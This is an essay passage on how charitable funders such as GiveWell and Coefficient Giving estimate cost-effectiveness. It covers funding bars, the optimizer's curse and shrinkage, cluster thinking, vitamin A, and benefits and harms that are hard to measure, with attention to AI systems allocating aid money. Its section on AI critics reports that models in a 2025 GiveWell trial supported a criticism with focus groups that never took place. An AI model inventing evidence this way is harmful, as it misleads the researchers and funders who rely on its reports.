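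Coefficient Giving has lowered its bar too. It said in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would now fund health programs that avert a DALY for up to $100, instead of the previous $50. It calculates that the new bar equals about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. If that is right, moving a dollar from a program at Coefficient Giving's bar to one at GiveWell's would do a third more good. Closing this gap was the main reason it gave for directing so much of its new spending to GiveWell.

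The conversion between the two scales is rough. When both funders rated the same sample of grants in 2025, Coefficient Giving's ratings of GiveWell's grants were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's own. For Coefficient Giving's grants, many of which support policy work and research, Coefficient Giving's ratings were about three times GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) settled on a conversion factor of 1.6, giving equal weight to both groups of researchers. A threefold disagreement about program C would be enough to drop it from 40,000 units to 13,300, well below A.

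Both funders expect far more money to arrive in the next few years. *The Economist* reported in August 2026 that the marginal cost of saving a child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving argued that this would be good news, because donors would have paid for all the cheap ways of saving lives and could then save more at a higher cost.

Berger is right that the total matters more than the price of the last life saved. But a rise that large could change which programs an allocator should choose. In the example, A does more good than B, the cash program, only while averting a death costs less than $12,700. At $15,000, the next dollar should go to B, assuming cash still does as much good as before.

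The expected money may not come; Coefficient Giving says much of it depends on extremely volatile assets. Coefficient Giving is still spending faster now, partly because lives are cheaper to save before other donors arrive and partly because charities need time to grow. In June 2025, GiveWell's staff thought there was a 40 percent chance their bar for top charities would be 10 or higher by the end of 2026, but it has since fallen to 6. An AI system that spends a funder's money needs the funder's current bar, or it will turn down programs the funder now wants to support.

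### How much modeling a decision needs

More analysis is worth doing only if it might change the decision. If an allocator choosing between A and B is confident that A costs between $3,000 and $8,000 per death averted, and that B costs more than $8,000, it doesn't need a better estimate to choose A.

After the United States cut foreign aid in early 2025, one of the groups that lost funding was the Alliance for International Medical Action (ALIMA), which supports clinics and hospitals in the far north of Cameroon. ALIMA had already withdrawn some staff, and GiveWell expected the rest to leave by December unless ALIMA received new funding. GiveWell therefore investigated a $1.9 million grant in four to six weeks instead of its usual two to three months.

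GiveWell's *ALIMA — Primary Healthcare and Malnutrition Treatment in Far North Cameroon* (2026) describes three simple models used to rate the program. The first added up the deaths averted for each illness that ALIMA treats and gave a rating of 8. The second compared the program with community health programs that GiveWell had already studied and gave about 9. The third adapted GiveWell's model of malnutrition treatment to sicker, hospitalized patients and gave 7 to 8.

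The agreement among the three models made GiveWell more confident, but it justified only a little more confidence. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 18* (2025) explains that the researchers built all three on the same estimates of several figures related to mortality, so an error in those estimates would push the models in the same direction. Varying the average death rate among sick children from 1 to 7 percent moved the main model's rating between 4 and 22. GiveWell also guessed that 30 percent of patients would find treatment without ALIMA. If the true share were 50 percent, the rating would fall below 6.

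GiveWell's bar for the grant was 10, and all three models fell below it. The researchers made up the difference with benefits they hadn't modeled, such as ALIMA's help with vaccination and disease outbreaks. The decision therefore depended on judgment, which seems defensible here because more staff might have left during another month of study, even though it would have narrowed some of the ranges. By December 2025 the program was running again and on track to treat as many children as GiveWell had expected. That is encouraging about delivery, but it doesn't show how many of those children would have died without treatment.

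Long models can lead to errors. GiveWell's main model for bednets had grown to 225 lines, and its staff think this complexity caused at least two errors. They have since written versions of 15 to 25 lines for all of GiveWell's top charities.

The same review suggests which checks are most useful. GiveWell's staff spent part of 2023 looking for flaws in their work on the top charities. They estimate that fixing those flaws led to about $37 million in additional grants in 2024 and prevented about $20 million in others, out of roughly $340 million. Most of the change came from comparing several sources for death rates instead of using one. GiveWell also found that 23 to 29 percent of young children in four countries would use nets without its campaigns, when it had assumed 5 to 10 percent would have them. This lowered those programs' ratings by 20 to 25 percent but didn't change any grants.

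### AI as a critic of aid research

GiveWell's researchers spend more than 70,000 hours a year on this work but can't check every program that thoroughly, which is one reason GiveWell ran a trial of AI critics in 2025. One model summarized the academic literature on a program. A model then read the summary alongside GiveWell's own research, listed 20 to 30 possible criticisms, checked whether GiveWell had already addressed them, and kept the best 15 or so.

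Some of the criticisms were good. GiveWell had estimated the effect of treating malnourished children partly by comparing their weight before and after treatment. One model's criticism was that programs admit children when their weight is unusually low, so some would have gained weight anyway. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimate. The models' output also included several concerns about malaria medicine that staff had identified separately, including the risk that officials overstate coverage because they undercount eligible children.

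The models also made things up. One raised a reasonable worry that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from building piped water systems, but supported it with focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place. Others criticized data that GiveWell doesn't use. The criticisms were more useful in areas that GiveWell had studied less, such as syphilis treatment, and rarely added anything on bednets. GiveWell didn't expect the exercise to lead to major changes in its grants.

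These results come from models that are now more than a year old. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that the useful share had doubled to around 30 percent. In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, an outside developer blames GiveWell's method for giving one model too much to do in a single pass, and has built a system that splits the work into six stages. GiveWell's account gives this some support. Its spreadsheets were too complex to feed to the models easily, so the models criticized estimates without being able to check the calculations behind them.

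Criticism of this quality is useful to an institution whose staff can discard the bad points in an hour, but it would be dangerous in an AI system that acted on its own criticisms of its estimates. Even when 30 percent of the criticisms are useful, a system that lowered a program's rating after each one would usually be responding to a mistake or a trivial point. Before changing a rating, the system should check the source behind each objection and work out whether the correction would change where the money goes.

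## Correcting for overestimates of the best-looking option

Even if an allocator's estimates are right on average, the highest of them is probably too high. An option can rank first because it is good or because errors in its estimate happened to favor it, so an allocator that always funds the top option tends to overestimate the options it funds. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

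In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one separately. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation (SD), or typical size, of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an allocator who picks that option expects to gain 0.85 on average but gets nothing, even though none of the estimates was biased.

The options don't have to be equal for this to happen. A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) runs roughly as follows:

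1. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. They may or may not be the same option.
2. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's.
3. So the winner's overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as the best option's.
4. The best option's overestimate is zero on average, because the estimates are unbiased and its estimate had no part in identifying it as the best.
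5. So the winner's overestimate is zero or more on average, and above zero if errors sometimes make the wrong option win.

The bias shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, because errors are then less likely to change which option looks best. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, an allocator choosing among three options whose true values are one SD apart picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates the value of its pick by 0.54 SDs. When the values are three SDs apart, it picks the best one 98 percent of the time and overestimates its pick by 0.07 SDs.

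Errors that the options share also do less harm. If GiveWell's estimate of how much malaria prevention raises later income is too high, the programs that depend on it gain an unfair advantage over cash transfers, but little advantage over each other.

### Searching more options

The more options an allocator compares, the luckier the winner's errors tend to be. If the options are all equally good and the errors have an SD of 1, the winner looks too good by these amounts:

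| Options compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

A human analyst might compare ten programs in a month, while an AI system could produce rough estimates for a thousand in a day. Suppose every program is really worth 20,000 units per $1 million, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 5,000. The highest of ten estimates will be about 27,700 on average, and the highest of a thousand about 36,200.

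Real programs differ in true value, so a wider search also finds better ones. The next table gives averages for the program with the highest estimate, assuming that the programs' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 8,000 units and an SD of 10,000.

| Programs searched | Error SD | Estimate of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 25,200 | 21,800 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 44,200 | 37,000 |
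| 10 | 30,000 | 56,700 | 12,900 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 110,500 | 18,300 |

At either level of accuracy, an allocator does better by searching a thousand programs than by searching ten. But ten careful estimates lead to a better choice than a thousand rough ones, even though the top program in the rough search looks more than four times as good. An AI system that can generate estimates with little effort should therefore spend some of its effort on making them more accurate, not just on adding more programs.

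### Shrinking the estimates

The standard correction is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards what is typical of such options, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. The allocator begins with a prior, which describes what it would expect of an option before seeing the estimate. The prior has a mean and an SD. Then:

corrected estimate = prior mean + *a* × (estimate − prior mean)

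*a* = 1 / (1 + (error SD / prior SD)²)

If the estimate has no error, *a* is 1 and the estimate is unchanged. If the error SD equals the prior SD, *a* is one half. If the error SD is ten times the prior SD, *a* is about 0.01, and the allocator learns almost nothing from the estimate.

The table applies this to the three programs from the earlier example, with a prior mean of 8,000 and a prior SD of 10,000. These figures and the error SDs are invented.

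| Program | Estimate | Error SD | *a* | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: malaria medicine | 25,400 | 5,000 | 0.80 | 21,900 |
| B: cash transfers | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.94 | 9,900 |
| C: policy campaign | 40,000 | 30,000 | 0.10 | 11,200 |

After the correction, A overtakes C and becomes the clear choice. C falls because its 2 percent chance of success is a guess, not because it is a gamble. If the allocator knew that the campaign had exactly a 2 percent chance of producing 2,000,000 units, the error would be zero and C would keep its 40,000.

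If all three estimates had been equally reliable, *a* would have been the same for each, and C would still have ranked first. When options share a prior and their estimates are equally reliable, the curse inflates the figures without changing their order. The inflation can still lead a funder to approve a program that belongs below its bar. A program rated 7 clears GiveWell's current bar of 6, but if similar programs average 4 and *a* is one half, the corrected rating is 5.5.

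Overestimates can do much more harm when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of them "grounded" and half "speculative". The true effects of all 30 came from the same bell curve, with a mean of zero and an SD of 100 lives per $1 million. The errors in the estimates had an SD of 50 lives for the grounded charities and 200 for the speculative ones. Over ten thousand runs, an allocator who picked the charity with the highest estimate chose a speculative one 93 percent of the time, and usually the top grounded charity would have been better. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. With shrinkage, the allocator chose a grounded charity 90 percent of the time and chose correctly between the top grounded and top speculative charities in 75 percent of runs.

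That simulation assumes, as titotal acknowledges, that the speculative charities' true effects vary no more than the grounded ones'. If their true effects were also four times as spread out, *a* would be 0.8 for both kinds, and the allocator would do best to follow the highest estimate. So to decide how far to discount a speculative cause, an allocator has to know how much the true effects of such causes vary, as well as how uncertain the estimate is.

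### Where the prior comes from

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued for this kind of correction in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was criticizing donors who multiply several rough guesses and act on the result. He compared a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Under that formula, the new restaurant would score about 3.97 and the older one about 4.70.

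BeerAdvocate can calculate the average rating of its beers, but nobody knows the average good that charities do per dollar, and it isn't obvious which average to use. An allocator could compare a deworming charity with the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind. Karnofsky therefore thought allocators should usually make the correction by judgment instead of by formula.

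He also used the formula to explain why allocators shouldn't give in to extravagant claims. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and someone claims that an act is worth *X*, on evidence so poor that the error SD is also *X*. The corrected value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100. So a bigger claim deserves less weight if the evidence for it is no better.

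This relies heavily on the bell curve, which makes very good options practically impossible. In Ord's data, the best health intervention does 60 times as much good as the median one. Under the prior in the example, a program worth 60 times the mean would be 47 SDs above it, so the allocator would dismiss almost any evidence that such a program existed. Karnofsky allowed for log-normal curves, which have a long upper tail. If the prior is log-normal with the same mean and SD, and the errors multiply the true value and are proportionally as large as before, the large gap between A and C disappears, and both corrected figures come to about 24,000.

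Luke Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Christian Smith, a former research analyst at GiveWell, disagreed in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, from 2019. He accepts the correction for organizations that have many past estimates and precise measurements of the outcomes, but these data don't exist for most of the causes that effective altruists consider. A donor who makes up a prior replaces one guess with another while appearing rigorous. Smith gives the example of his own estimate of the chance that someone will emulate a human brain on a computer in his lifetime. He starts at 1 in 10,000, changes his mind to 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

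Smith also thinks Karnofsky's intuitive corrections shouldn't be called "Bayesian". Anyone who really has a prior, even a poorly justified one, can write it down and do the calculation. If Karnofsky can't, Smith argues, he is just thinking critically, which is sensible but isn't a mathematical method.

The running example supports much of Smith's case. A still beats C if the allocator changes the prior mean, unless the average program is worth more than about 23,300 units. But if the allocator decides that policy campaigns vary more than other programs and raises the prior SD for campaigns above about 26,000, C is ahead again. An allocator that has studied dozens of malaria programs and two or three campaigns has little basis for choosing between an SD of 10,000 and one of 30,000 for campaigns.

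But ranking options by their raw estimates to avoid choosing a prior is equivalent to setting *a* to 1 for all of them, which is correct only if the errors are negligible compared with the real differences. That is a much less plausible guess than most priors. Smith doesn't recommend ranking by raw estimates either. He suggests using several models, consulting experts, and funding work whose results someone can observe soon enough to learn from.

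Allocators who compare enough similar options can estimate the prior from the results themselves. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that both Smith and Winkler's paper and one of his own used this approach, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to A/B tests, the randomized trials that companies use to choose between versions of a product. An AI system with estimates for a thousand malaria districts could estimate its prior from them. If the estimates have an SD of about 11,200 and their errors an SD of 5,000, the true values must have an SD of about 10,000, assuming the errors are unrelated to the true values. The system would still need an independent check on its errors, and the method would help little with the first policy campaign it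 assesses.

### Cluster thinking

Karnofsky later proposed a way to limit the influence of weak estimates without specifying a prior. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he defines sequence thinking as making a best guess on each question, combining the guesses in a single model and accepting the model's conclusion. In cluster thinking, the allocator considers what decision each of several perspectives implies and weighs these conclusions by how robust each perspective is. An uncertain perspective gets limited weight however large the number it produces. For example, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty counts for no more than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

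He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds basic research in the hope of eventually colonizing space. A sequence thinker might cut the vaccine estimate by half for weak evidence and by half again for doubts about the organization, and cut the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent. Together, these cuts divide the vaccine estimate by 4 and the space estimate by 8,000. Space research still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, and it is easy to get an estimate that high by assuming enough future people. A cluster thinker counts the space estimate as one weak point in favor of space research and weighs it against expert opinion and the track record of similar charities, which favor vaccines.

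Karnofsky's best argument is that an analyst may overlook a necessary condition. An estimate based on ten conditions, each given a probability of 50 to 80 percent, can be wildly wrong if there is an eleventh that is very unlikely. Adjusting the ten probabilities won't reveal the omission, but estimating from a separate perspective might. He also points out that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let one extreme result dominate.

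A cluster thinker will sometimes pass over an option that really is thousands of times better. Karnofsky accepts that sequence thinking is better for generating ideas and finding such options, and recommends cluster thinking for the final decision. Cluster thinking is also hard for others to check, because the weights on the perspectives are rarely explicit. And if an allocator picks the option that looks best after the weighing, errors in that judgment can favor the chosen option too. Replacing a calculation with a less reliable judgment makes the optimizer's curse worse, as titotal says of gut feelings.

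An AI system can easily assess a charity from ten points of view, but agreement among the ten assessments justifies little extra confidence if one model wrote them all from the same sources. The same is true of the agreement among GiveWell's three models of the ALIMA program. A developer who wants the benefits of cluster thinking has to supply independent evidence, such as audits, the charity's past results and the opinions of people who know the program.

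### Correcting the inputs instead

GiveWell has chosen to apply most of its skepticism to the inputs of its models. It explained why in December 2023, in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, partly in reply to Noah Haber, a winner of its contest for criticism. Haber had recommended calculating a range for each program and ranking programs by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile, which the true value has an 80 percent chance of exceeding.

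GiveWell's main objection is that this would count the same doubts twice. For example, its large cut to the deworming estimate already accounts for the result being unreplicated and seeming implausibly large. In the running example, the 20th percentile after shrinkage is about 7,800 for B and 3,200 for C, so applying Haber's rule to the corrected estimates would rank C below B even though C's best estimate is higher. The rule makes more sense for raw estimates, where it would rank A first, C second and B third, as shrinkage does.

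GiveWell also finds it easier to apply common sense to one input than to a final rating. Its staff have some idea of how much a course of deworming pills could plausibly raise an adult's income, but much less idea of how cost-effective a deworming program should be unless they calculate it from such inputs.

The method works only if the staff are skeptical about every input that needs it, and GiveWell found some inputs they hadn't questioned enough. Mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide makes bednets less effective, and GiveWell had estimated it by averaging each country's test results, though in many countries the share of mosquitoes that died ranged from 0 to 100 percent across tests. GiveWell took the averages at face value and reduced the estimated effect of nets by 59 percent in Chad but only 14 percent in neighboring Nigeria. It had also assumed that the rotavirus vaccine could address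 2 percent of young children's diarrhea deaths in Bihar, India, compared with 36 percent in Bauchi, Nigeria, although an Indian trial had found that the vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis cases by 54 percent. Dividing data by country, age and disease leaves less data behind each figure, so chance has more influence on which place looks best.

Titotal doubts that correcting inputs is enough, because GiveWell treats each program separately and then selects among them. In theory, the selection needs no further correction if every estimate is already the best guess given all the evidence, including the prior, because the highest estimate is then not too high on average. In practice, some error will remain, and it grows when analysts multiply inputs together. Six independent inputs that are each typically off by 20 percent give a product that is typically off by about 50 percent. GiveWell's approach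 therefore seems right as a first step, but a program that comes far ahead of similar ones still deserves suspicion. GiveWell agrees to some extent, since it re-examines its models when programs differ surprisingly. It also admits that it can't tell whether its corrections make its estimates more accurate, because it rarely observes the true values.

### Vitamin A

Vitamin A supplements look like a top option if judged only by their price and trial results. They cost $1 to $2 per child per year, and GiveWell's *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs* (2026) reports that 11 large randomized trials found they reduced deaths among children aged six months to five years by 19 percent on average. But GiveWell estimates that they now reduce deaths by only 1 to 11 percent, depending on the place, with a median of 4 percent.

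Most of this drop comes from differences between the trials and current programs, not from the optimizer's curse. Researchers ran most of the trials in the 1980s and 1990s, when vitamin A deficiency was probably more common and more children died of infectious diseases. The supplements seem to work mainly by preventing deaths from diarrhea and measles, and vaccination has since made measles much rarer. The trials also gave a dose every five months on average, while current programs give one every six. Because a dose lasts only about four months, GiveWell reduced its estimate by 17 percent for this difference alone. These adjustments would be necessary even if the trials had measured their own effects perfectly.

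Selection bias is a separate problem. Rafe Meager and Witold Wiecek found statistical signs that disappointing vitamin A studies had gone unpublished, and correcting for this halved the estimated effect. GiveWell responded by using only the 11 large trials designed to measure deaths, which would have been hard to hide. Two scientists who had worked on such trials told GiveWell they were confident that none had gone unpublished. GiveWell therefore makes no deduction for publication bias.

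That change had only a small effect on the estimate. GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2024) started from a 24 percent reduction in deaths, based on a broader set of trials. GiveWell cut that figure by a quarter to account for possible weaknesses in the studies, leaving 18 percent, close to the 19 percent it uses now. The choice of 24 percent also involved some selection, because another method of combining the same trials gave 12 percent.

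The largest trial, conducted in India from 1999 to 2004, found a 4 percent reduction, with a range from an 11 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. GiveWell thinks the researchers overstated how many children received the supplements, but its estimates for current programs still fall almost entirely within that trial's range.

Despite the smaller effect, GiveWell rated its latest published vitamin A grant to the charity Helen Keller Intl at 25 times its cash benchmark, up from about 9 times for the charity's program in 2017. The two models differ too much for a close comparison, but GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 27* (2026) attributes the increase to more precise estimates for each location, which let GiveWell direct money to the places where the supplements do the most good.

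The optimizer's curse can return when GiveWell chooses among places partly by their estimated rates of vitamin A deficiency. These estimates can be very poor. A 2021 survey in Nigeria put the rate among young children at either 54 percent or 1.2 percent, depending on the blood marker. GiveWell combined the two, which lowered its estimate considerably. But if it funds the places with the highest estimated need, it will tend to pick some where the surveys overstated that need. GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl* (2025) says that for places close to the funding bar, staff also consider the strength of the evidence on deficiency and the government's support for the program.

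A new survey of the chosen places would help more than re-examining the old one, because the new survey's errors would not have affected the choice. GiveWell is paying for research on how to measure deficiency and has considered a new trial of the supplements, though in most locations a trial would need more than a million children. An AI system that ranks thousands of districts should set aside some money for new data on the few it selects, and it should use the new figures even when they make its first choice look worse.

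## Benefits and harms that are hard to measure

Critics say that effective altruists look for good programs where benefits are easy to measure, and so may miss better ones. The philosopher Crary (2024) objects that they recommend programs whose benefits they can show with randomized trials and the metrics of welfare economics, and then present this highly technical method as plain reason and evidence.

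The streetlight objection is about uneven measurement across programs. Analysts measure nearly all the good that some programs do and much less of the good that others do. An allocator that ranks programs by measured good per dollar will therefore favor those that are easy to measure, whether or not they help people more. If analysts measured 40 percent of every program's benefit, their totals would be too low but their ranking would be right.

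### Two equal programs

Suppose the first $1 million given to either program D or program E produces 20,000 units of value, and the second million produces 10,000 because the best opportunities are already funded. Analysts measure all of D's benefit but only 40 percent of E's.

| | First $1 million | Second $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| D: true and measured value | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| E: true value | 20,000 | 10,000 |
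| E: measured value | 8,000 | 4,000 |

An allocator that goes by measured value and has $2 million gives both millions to D, because the second million has a measured value of 10,000 units at D and 8,000 at E. That produces 30,000 units, while giving a million to each program would have produced 40,000. With $1 million, the allocator loses nothing by choosing D, but it would make the same choice even if E did twice as much good.

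The allocator can correct the ranking by dividing each program's measured value by the share of its benefit that analysts have measured. For E, this means multiplying by 2.5, which has the same effect as lowering E's funding bar to 40 percent of the usual figure.

Nobody knows exactly what share of E's benefit analysts have measured, but a bound is often enough. E should get the second million if its first million actually produces more than 10,000 units, which is true if analysts have measured less than 80 percent of its benefit. So the allocator only has to judge whether more than a fifth of the benefit is missing from the estimate.

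A multiplier works only if the unmeasured benefits rise and fall with the measured ones. It leaves a measured benefit of zero at zero, and it can't turn a benefit into a harm. In those cases the allocator has to add or subtract an estimate. It should also identify what is missing from D, because any charity can claim that its best work goes unmeasured.

Benefits go unmeasured for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. There is no agreed measure of autonomy, dignity or solidarity. Researchers could measure stigma and depression but seldom do. Some programs have effects that are easy to count, such as deaths, but run only once or across a whole country, so researchers can't test them in a randomized trial.

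### Autonomy

GiveWell (2025) estimates that a year of modern contraception is worth about 0.7 units. This estimate counts better health, higher earnings for women, more resources for the children they already have, and women's wellbeing. It counts autonomy only to the extent that it leads to these benefits. Several donors, staff members and experts thought autonomy should also count for its own sake. GiveWell left that value out because it had no reliable way to quantify it, and because it doesn't count the autonomy that people gain from clubfoot treatment either.

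The second reason is weak. Leaving autonomy out of every estimate is fair only if autonomy makes up the same share of every program's benefit. It surely makes up a larger share for contraception than for malaria medicine for infants, so leaving it out favors the medicine. GiveWell could be just as consistent by assigning autonomy a value in both estimates.

Putting a number on the value of autonomy requires a judgment that more data can't replace. What women pay for contraceptives implies a value of 0.02 to 0.3 units a year, and two trials that measured mental health imply 1.1 to 3.4 units a year. Neither method isolates the value of autonomy itself.

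The judgment is easier if the allocator first works out how large the unmeasured effect must be to change the decision. At GiveWell's current bar of 6, a program worth 0.7 units per year of contraception can cost up to about $33 per year. A program that costs $50 would need another 0.35 units, the value of raising one person's consumption by 27 percent for a year. A funder can decide whether a year of control over one's own fertility is worth that much without a theory of autonomy. But GiveWell's wellbeing figure already reflects women's greater sense of control, so the funder should avoid counting it twice.

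In 2025 GiveWell also commissioned IDinsight to extend its surveys of recipients' preferences to trade-offs involving family planning. The answers should help show how much people want contraception, but GiveWell warns that women may be misinformed about its benefits or may not fully consider the benefits to their families.

Family planning programs can also take away women's autonomy. Recent interviews suggest that some staff in Africa subtly pressure women into using long-acting methods. GiveWell treats coercion as a reason to refuse funding, whatever the program's rating, and doesn't try to quantify it. That seems right, but the funder still has to find out whether coercion is happening. GiveWell funded mobile clinics in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, a program it rated at 10 to 14 times its benchmark. Its *MSI Reproductive Choices* (2025) explained that GiveWell was paying separately for an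 evaluation that would examine the risk of unwanted contraception, among other things.

### Stigma and depression

An obstetric fistula is a hole between the vagina and the bladder or rectum, which usually forms during a long obstructed labor. A woman with a fistula leaks urine or feces constantly, and her husband and neighbors may shun her. GiveWell's *Surgery to Repair Obstetric Fistula* (2021) puts the cost of an operation at $1,169. About 70 percent of operations succeed physically. GiveWell guesses that 75 percent of these let the woman return to a normal life, and that 15 percent of all operations would have happened without the charity. The cost for each additional woman who returns to a normal life is therefore $1,169 ÷ (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.85), or $2,620. This is $79 for each of the 33 years she can still expect to live.

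GiveWell judged that the surgery did not meet its standard. It had found no strong evidence that women's social and emotional lives improve afterward, partly because few researchers had followed up with patients.

Researchers know how to measure depression and social isolation, so follow-up is worth paying for if the results could change the decision. The cost would rise to $119 a year if only half of the physically successful operations restored a normal life, and fall to $60 if all of them did.

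The severity rating could matter more. Health researchers rate a fistula at 0.342 on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). GiveWell gives a year of disability a weight of 2.3, so each year without a fistula is worth 0.79 units and the surgery rates a little under 3. For the surgery to reach the current bar of 6, the true severity would have to be about 0.72, nearly twice the rating for untreated loss of both arms. That is high, but perhaps not absurd for a woman whose family has abandoned her. Interviews with women before and after surgery would give a better estimate of severity than another analyst's guess.

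GiveWell now says its moral weights may miss some benefits of fistula surgery, including reduced stigma and better mental health. It hasn't settled on a way to include such benefits but plans to keep looking.

### Programs without trials

A government that passes a national law can't randomly exempt half the country from it. Most political campaigns can't create a random comparison group either. An analyst can still compare the country with similar ones, check whether each step in the program's plan happened, and find out how often such efforts succeed.

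These methods give less reliable estimates, so an allocator should shrink them further, but not to zero. The absence of a trial isn't evidence that a program fails. South Korea went from poverty to wealth within a generation, and nobody could have tested most of the likely causes in a trial. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, is fairly confident that foreign charity was not among the most significant causes.

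Even where researchers can run trials, the results can be inconclusive. GiveWell found five studies of how many unintended pregnancies a year of contraception prevents. Their results ranged from 0.59 pregnancies prevented, in Bangladesh, to 0.57 extra pregnancies, in Zambia. GiveWell combined the studies and reduced the result to allow for their flaws, which gave 0.27 pregnancies prevented. It then averaged this with 0.34, a figure based on surveys in 17 countries. The surveys weren't randomized, but without them, an analyst would have had only five small or flawed studies.

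### Wenar's charge about harms

In March 2024 the philosopher Leif Wenar published *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* in *Wired*. He charged that GiveWell leaves many well-known harms of aid out of its estimates, and that it advertises the lives it thinks it has saved but not the deaths it may have caused. He compared aid to a drug with known side effects, and didn't claim that it never works. Schliesser stresses a part of the charge that he thinks Wenar's critics missed, which is that aid predictably benefits people who make careers in it and can distort local incentives and power in ways that hurt those who suffer most.

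GiveWell answered that its research already accounts for possible downsides. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that neither side effects nor uncertainty justifies giving up on effective altruism. He argued that most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, so people who help only those nearby abandon those in the greatest need. After Wenar returned to the subject in *Open Letter to Young EAs* (Wenar, 2024), a reader responded that he was asking people to imagine the harms of acting but not the likelier harms of doing nothing, much as opponents of vaccines dwell on rare side effects.

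An allocator should compare the net effects of acting and not acting, but the comparison is only as good as its list of harms. Joshi, of the charity analysts SoGive, examined more than 60 effects that an earlier GiveWell model covered only with rough guesses. Eighteen of them lowered a program's rating, including drug resistance, weaker natural immunity to malaria, and inflation. None of the 18 was an effect on local politics, violence or the balance of power. So GiveWell was counting harms, but not the ones that Wenar and Schliesser emphasize.

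Unmeasured harms would have to be as bad as the deaths of about 3,100 young children to bring the malaria medicine grant in Chad, one of GiveWell's best, down from 16 to the bar of 6. No critic has offered evidence of harm close to that scale. But Wenar's charge matters most for programs near the bar. A program rated 7 would fall below it if unmeasured harms canceled more than a seventh of its benefit.

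Including more of a program's measurable effects can make a cost-effectiveness estimate less accurate. *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading*, a critique of the bednet charity Against Malaria Foundation, notes that analysts can estimate the extra benefits of nets, such as fewer nonfatal cases of malaria, about as accurately as deaths. Damage to the local economy or to a community's independence is much harder to estimate. An analyst who adds the extra benefits but leaves out this damage will overrate the program.

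### Does a rough estimate solve the problem?

Defenders of cost-effectiveness respond to all of these worries by arguing that a rough estimate is better than none, and that an expected value can include any effect, however uncertain. On this view, if nobody can measure the stigma that surgery relieves, the analyst should enter a best guess.

This works when the analyst actually enters an estimate. GiveWell added 34 percent for other effects in Chad, which is rough but surely closer to the truth than zero.

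In the model Joshi examined, however, GiveWell discounted its guesses before using them. It scored each one on how well evidence supported it, how easy the effect was to model and how consistent it was with GiveWell's other work. Guesses with a low total score got little weight. GiveWell guessed that deworming's long-run benefits other than income would add 40 percent to its value, but gave this guess a weight of only 10 percent, so it added 4 percent. It also guessed that deworming was worth 35 percent less because many people would have got the pills anyway, but subtracted only 14 percent.

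Joshi accepts such discounts for benefits, since doing good is hard and charities should have to prove their claims. But he points out that discounting a possible harm makes a program look better because the evidence about that harm is poor. He is right, although GiveWell's method was still cautious overall. For deworming, the undiscounted guesses add up to a gain of 47 percent, and the discounted ones to about 21 percent. The method mainly favored programs with large, uncertain harms over those with large, uncertain benefits.

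The model had a question mark instead of a guess in the rows for how bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A affect the number of children people have. A spreadsheet treats a blank as zero, so the analyst had in effect estimated that these programs don't change fertility.

A benefit or harm can also be deliberately valued at zero. GiveWell gives no value to the lives that never begin because of contraception. It consulted experts, staff and donors, explained its reasons, and built its model so that anyone who disagrees can enter another number. Valuing those lives at even 20 percent as much as existing lives would make contraception programs harmful on balance. An expected value calculation can't determine the right number, because that depends on a moral view.

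Funders can also weigh unmeasured factors after doing the calculation. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, explains that Coefficient Giving's staff consider factors such as a charity's leadership and track record separately from their rough models. This avoids false precision, but nobody can tell whether these factors affected a decision unless the staff record how much weight they gave them.

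The defense therefore holds if the allocator gives every important effect a figure or a range, treats harms as seriously as benefits, and asks the same questions about each program. It fails if the allocator describes an effect in the written report but leaves it out of the calculation.

### What training rewards

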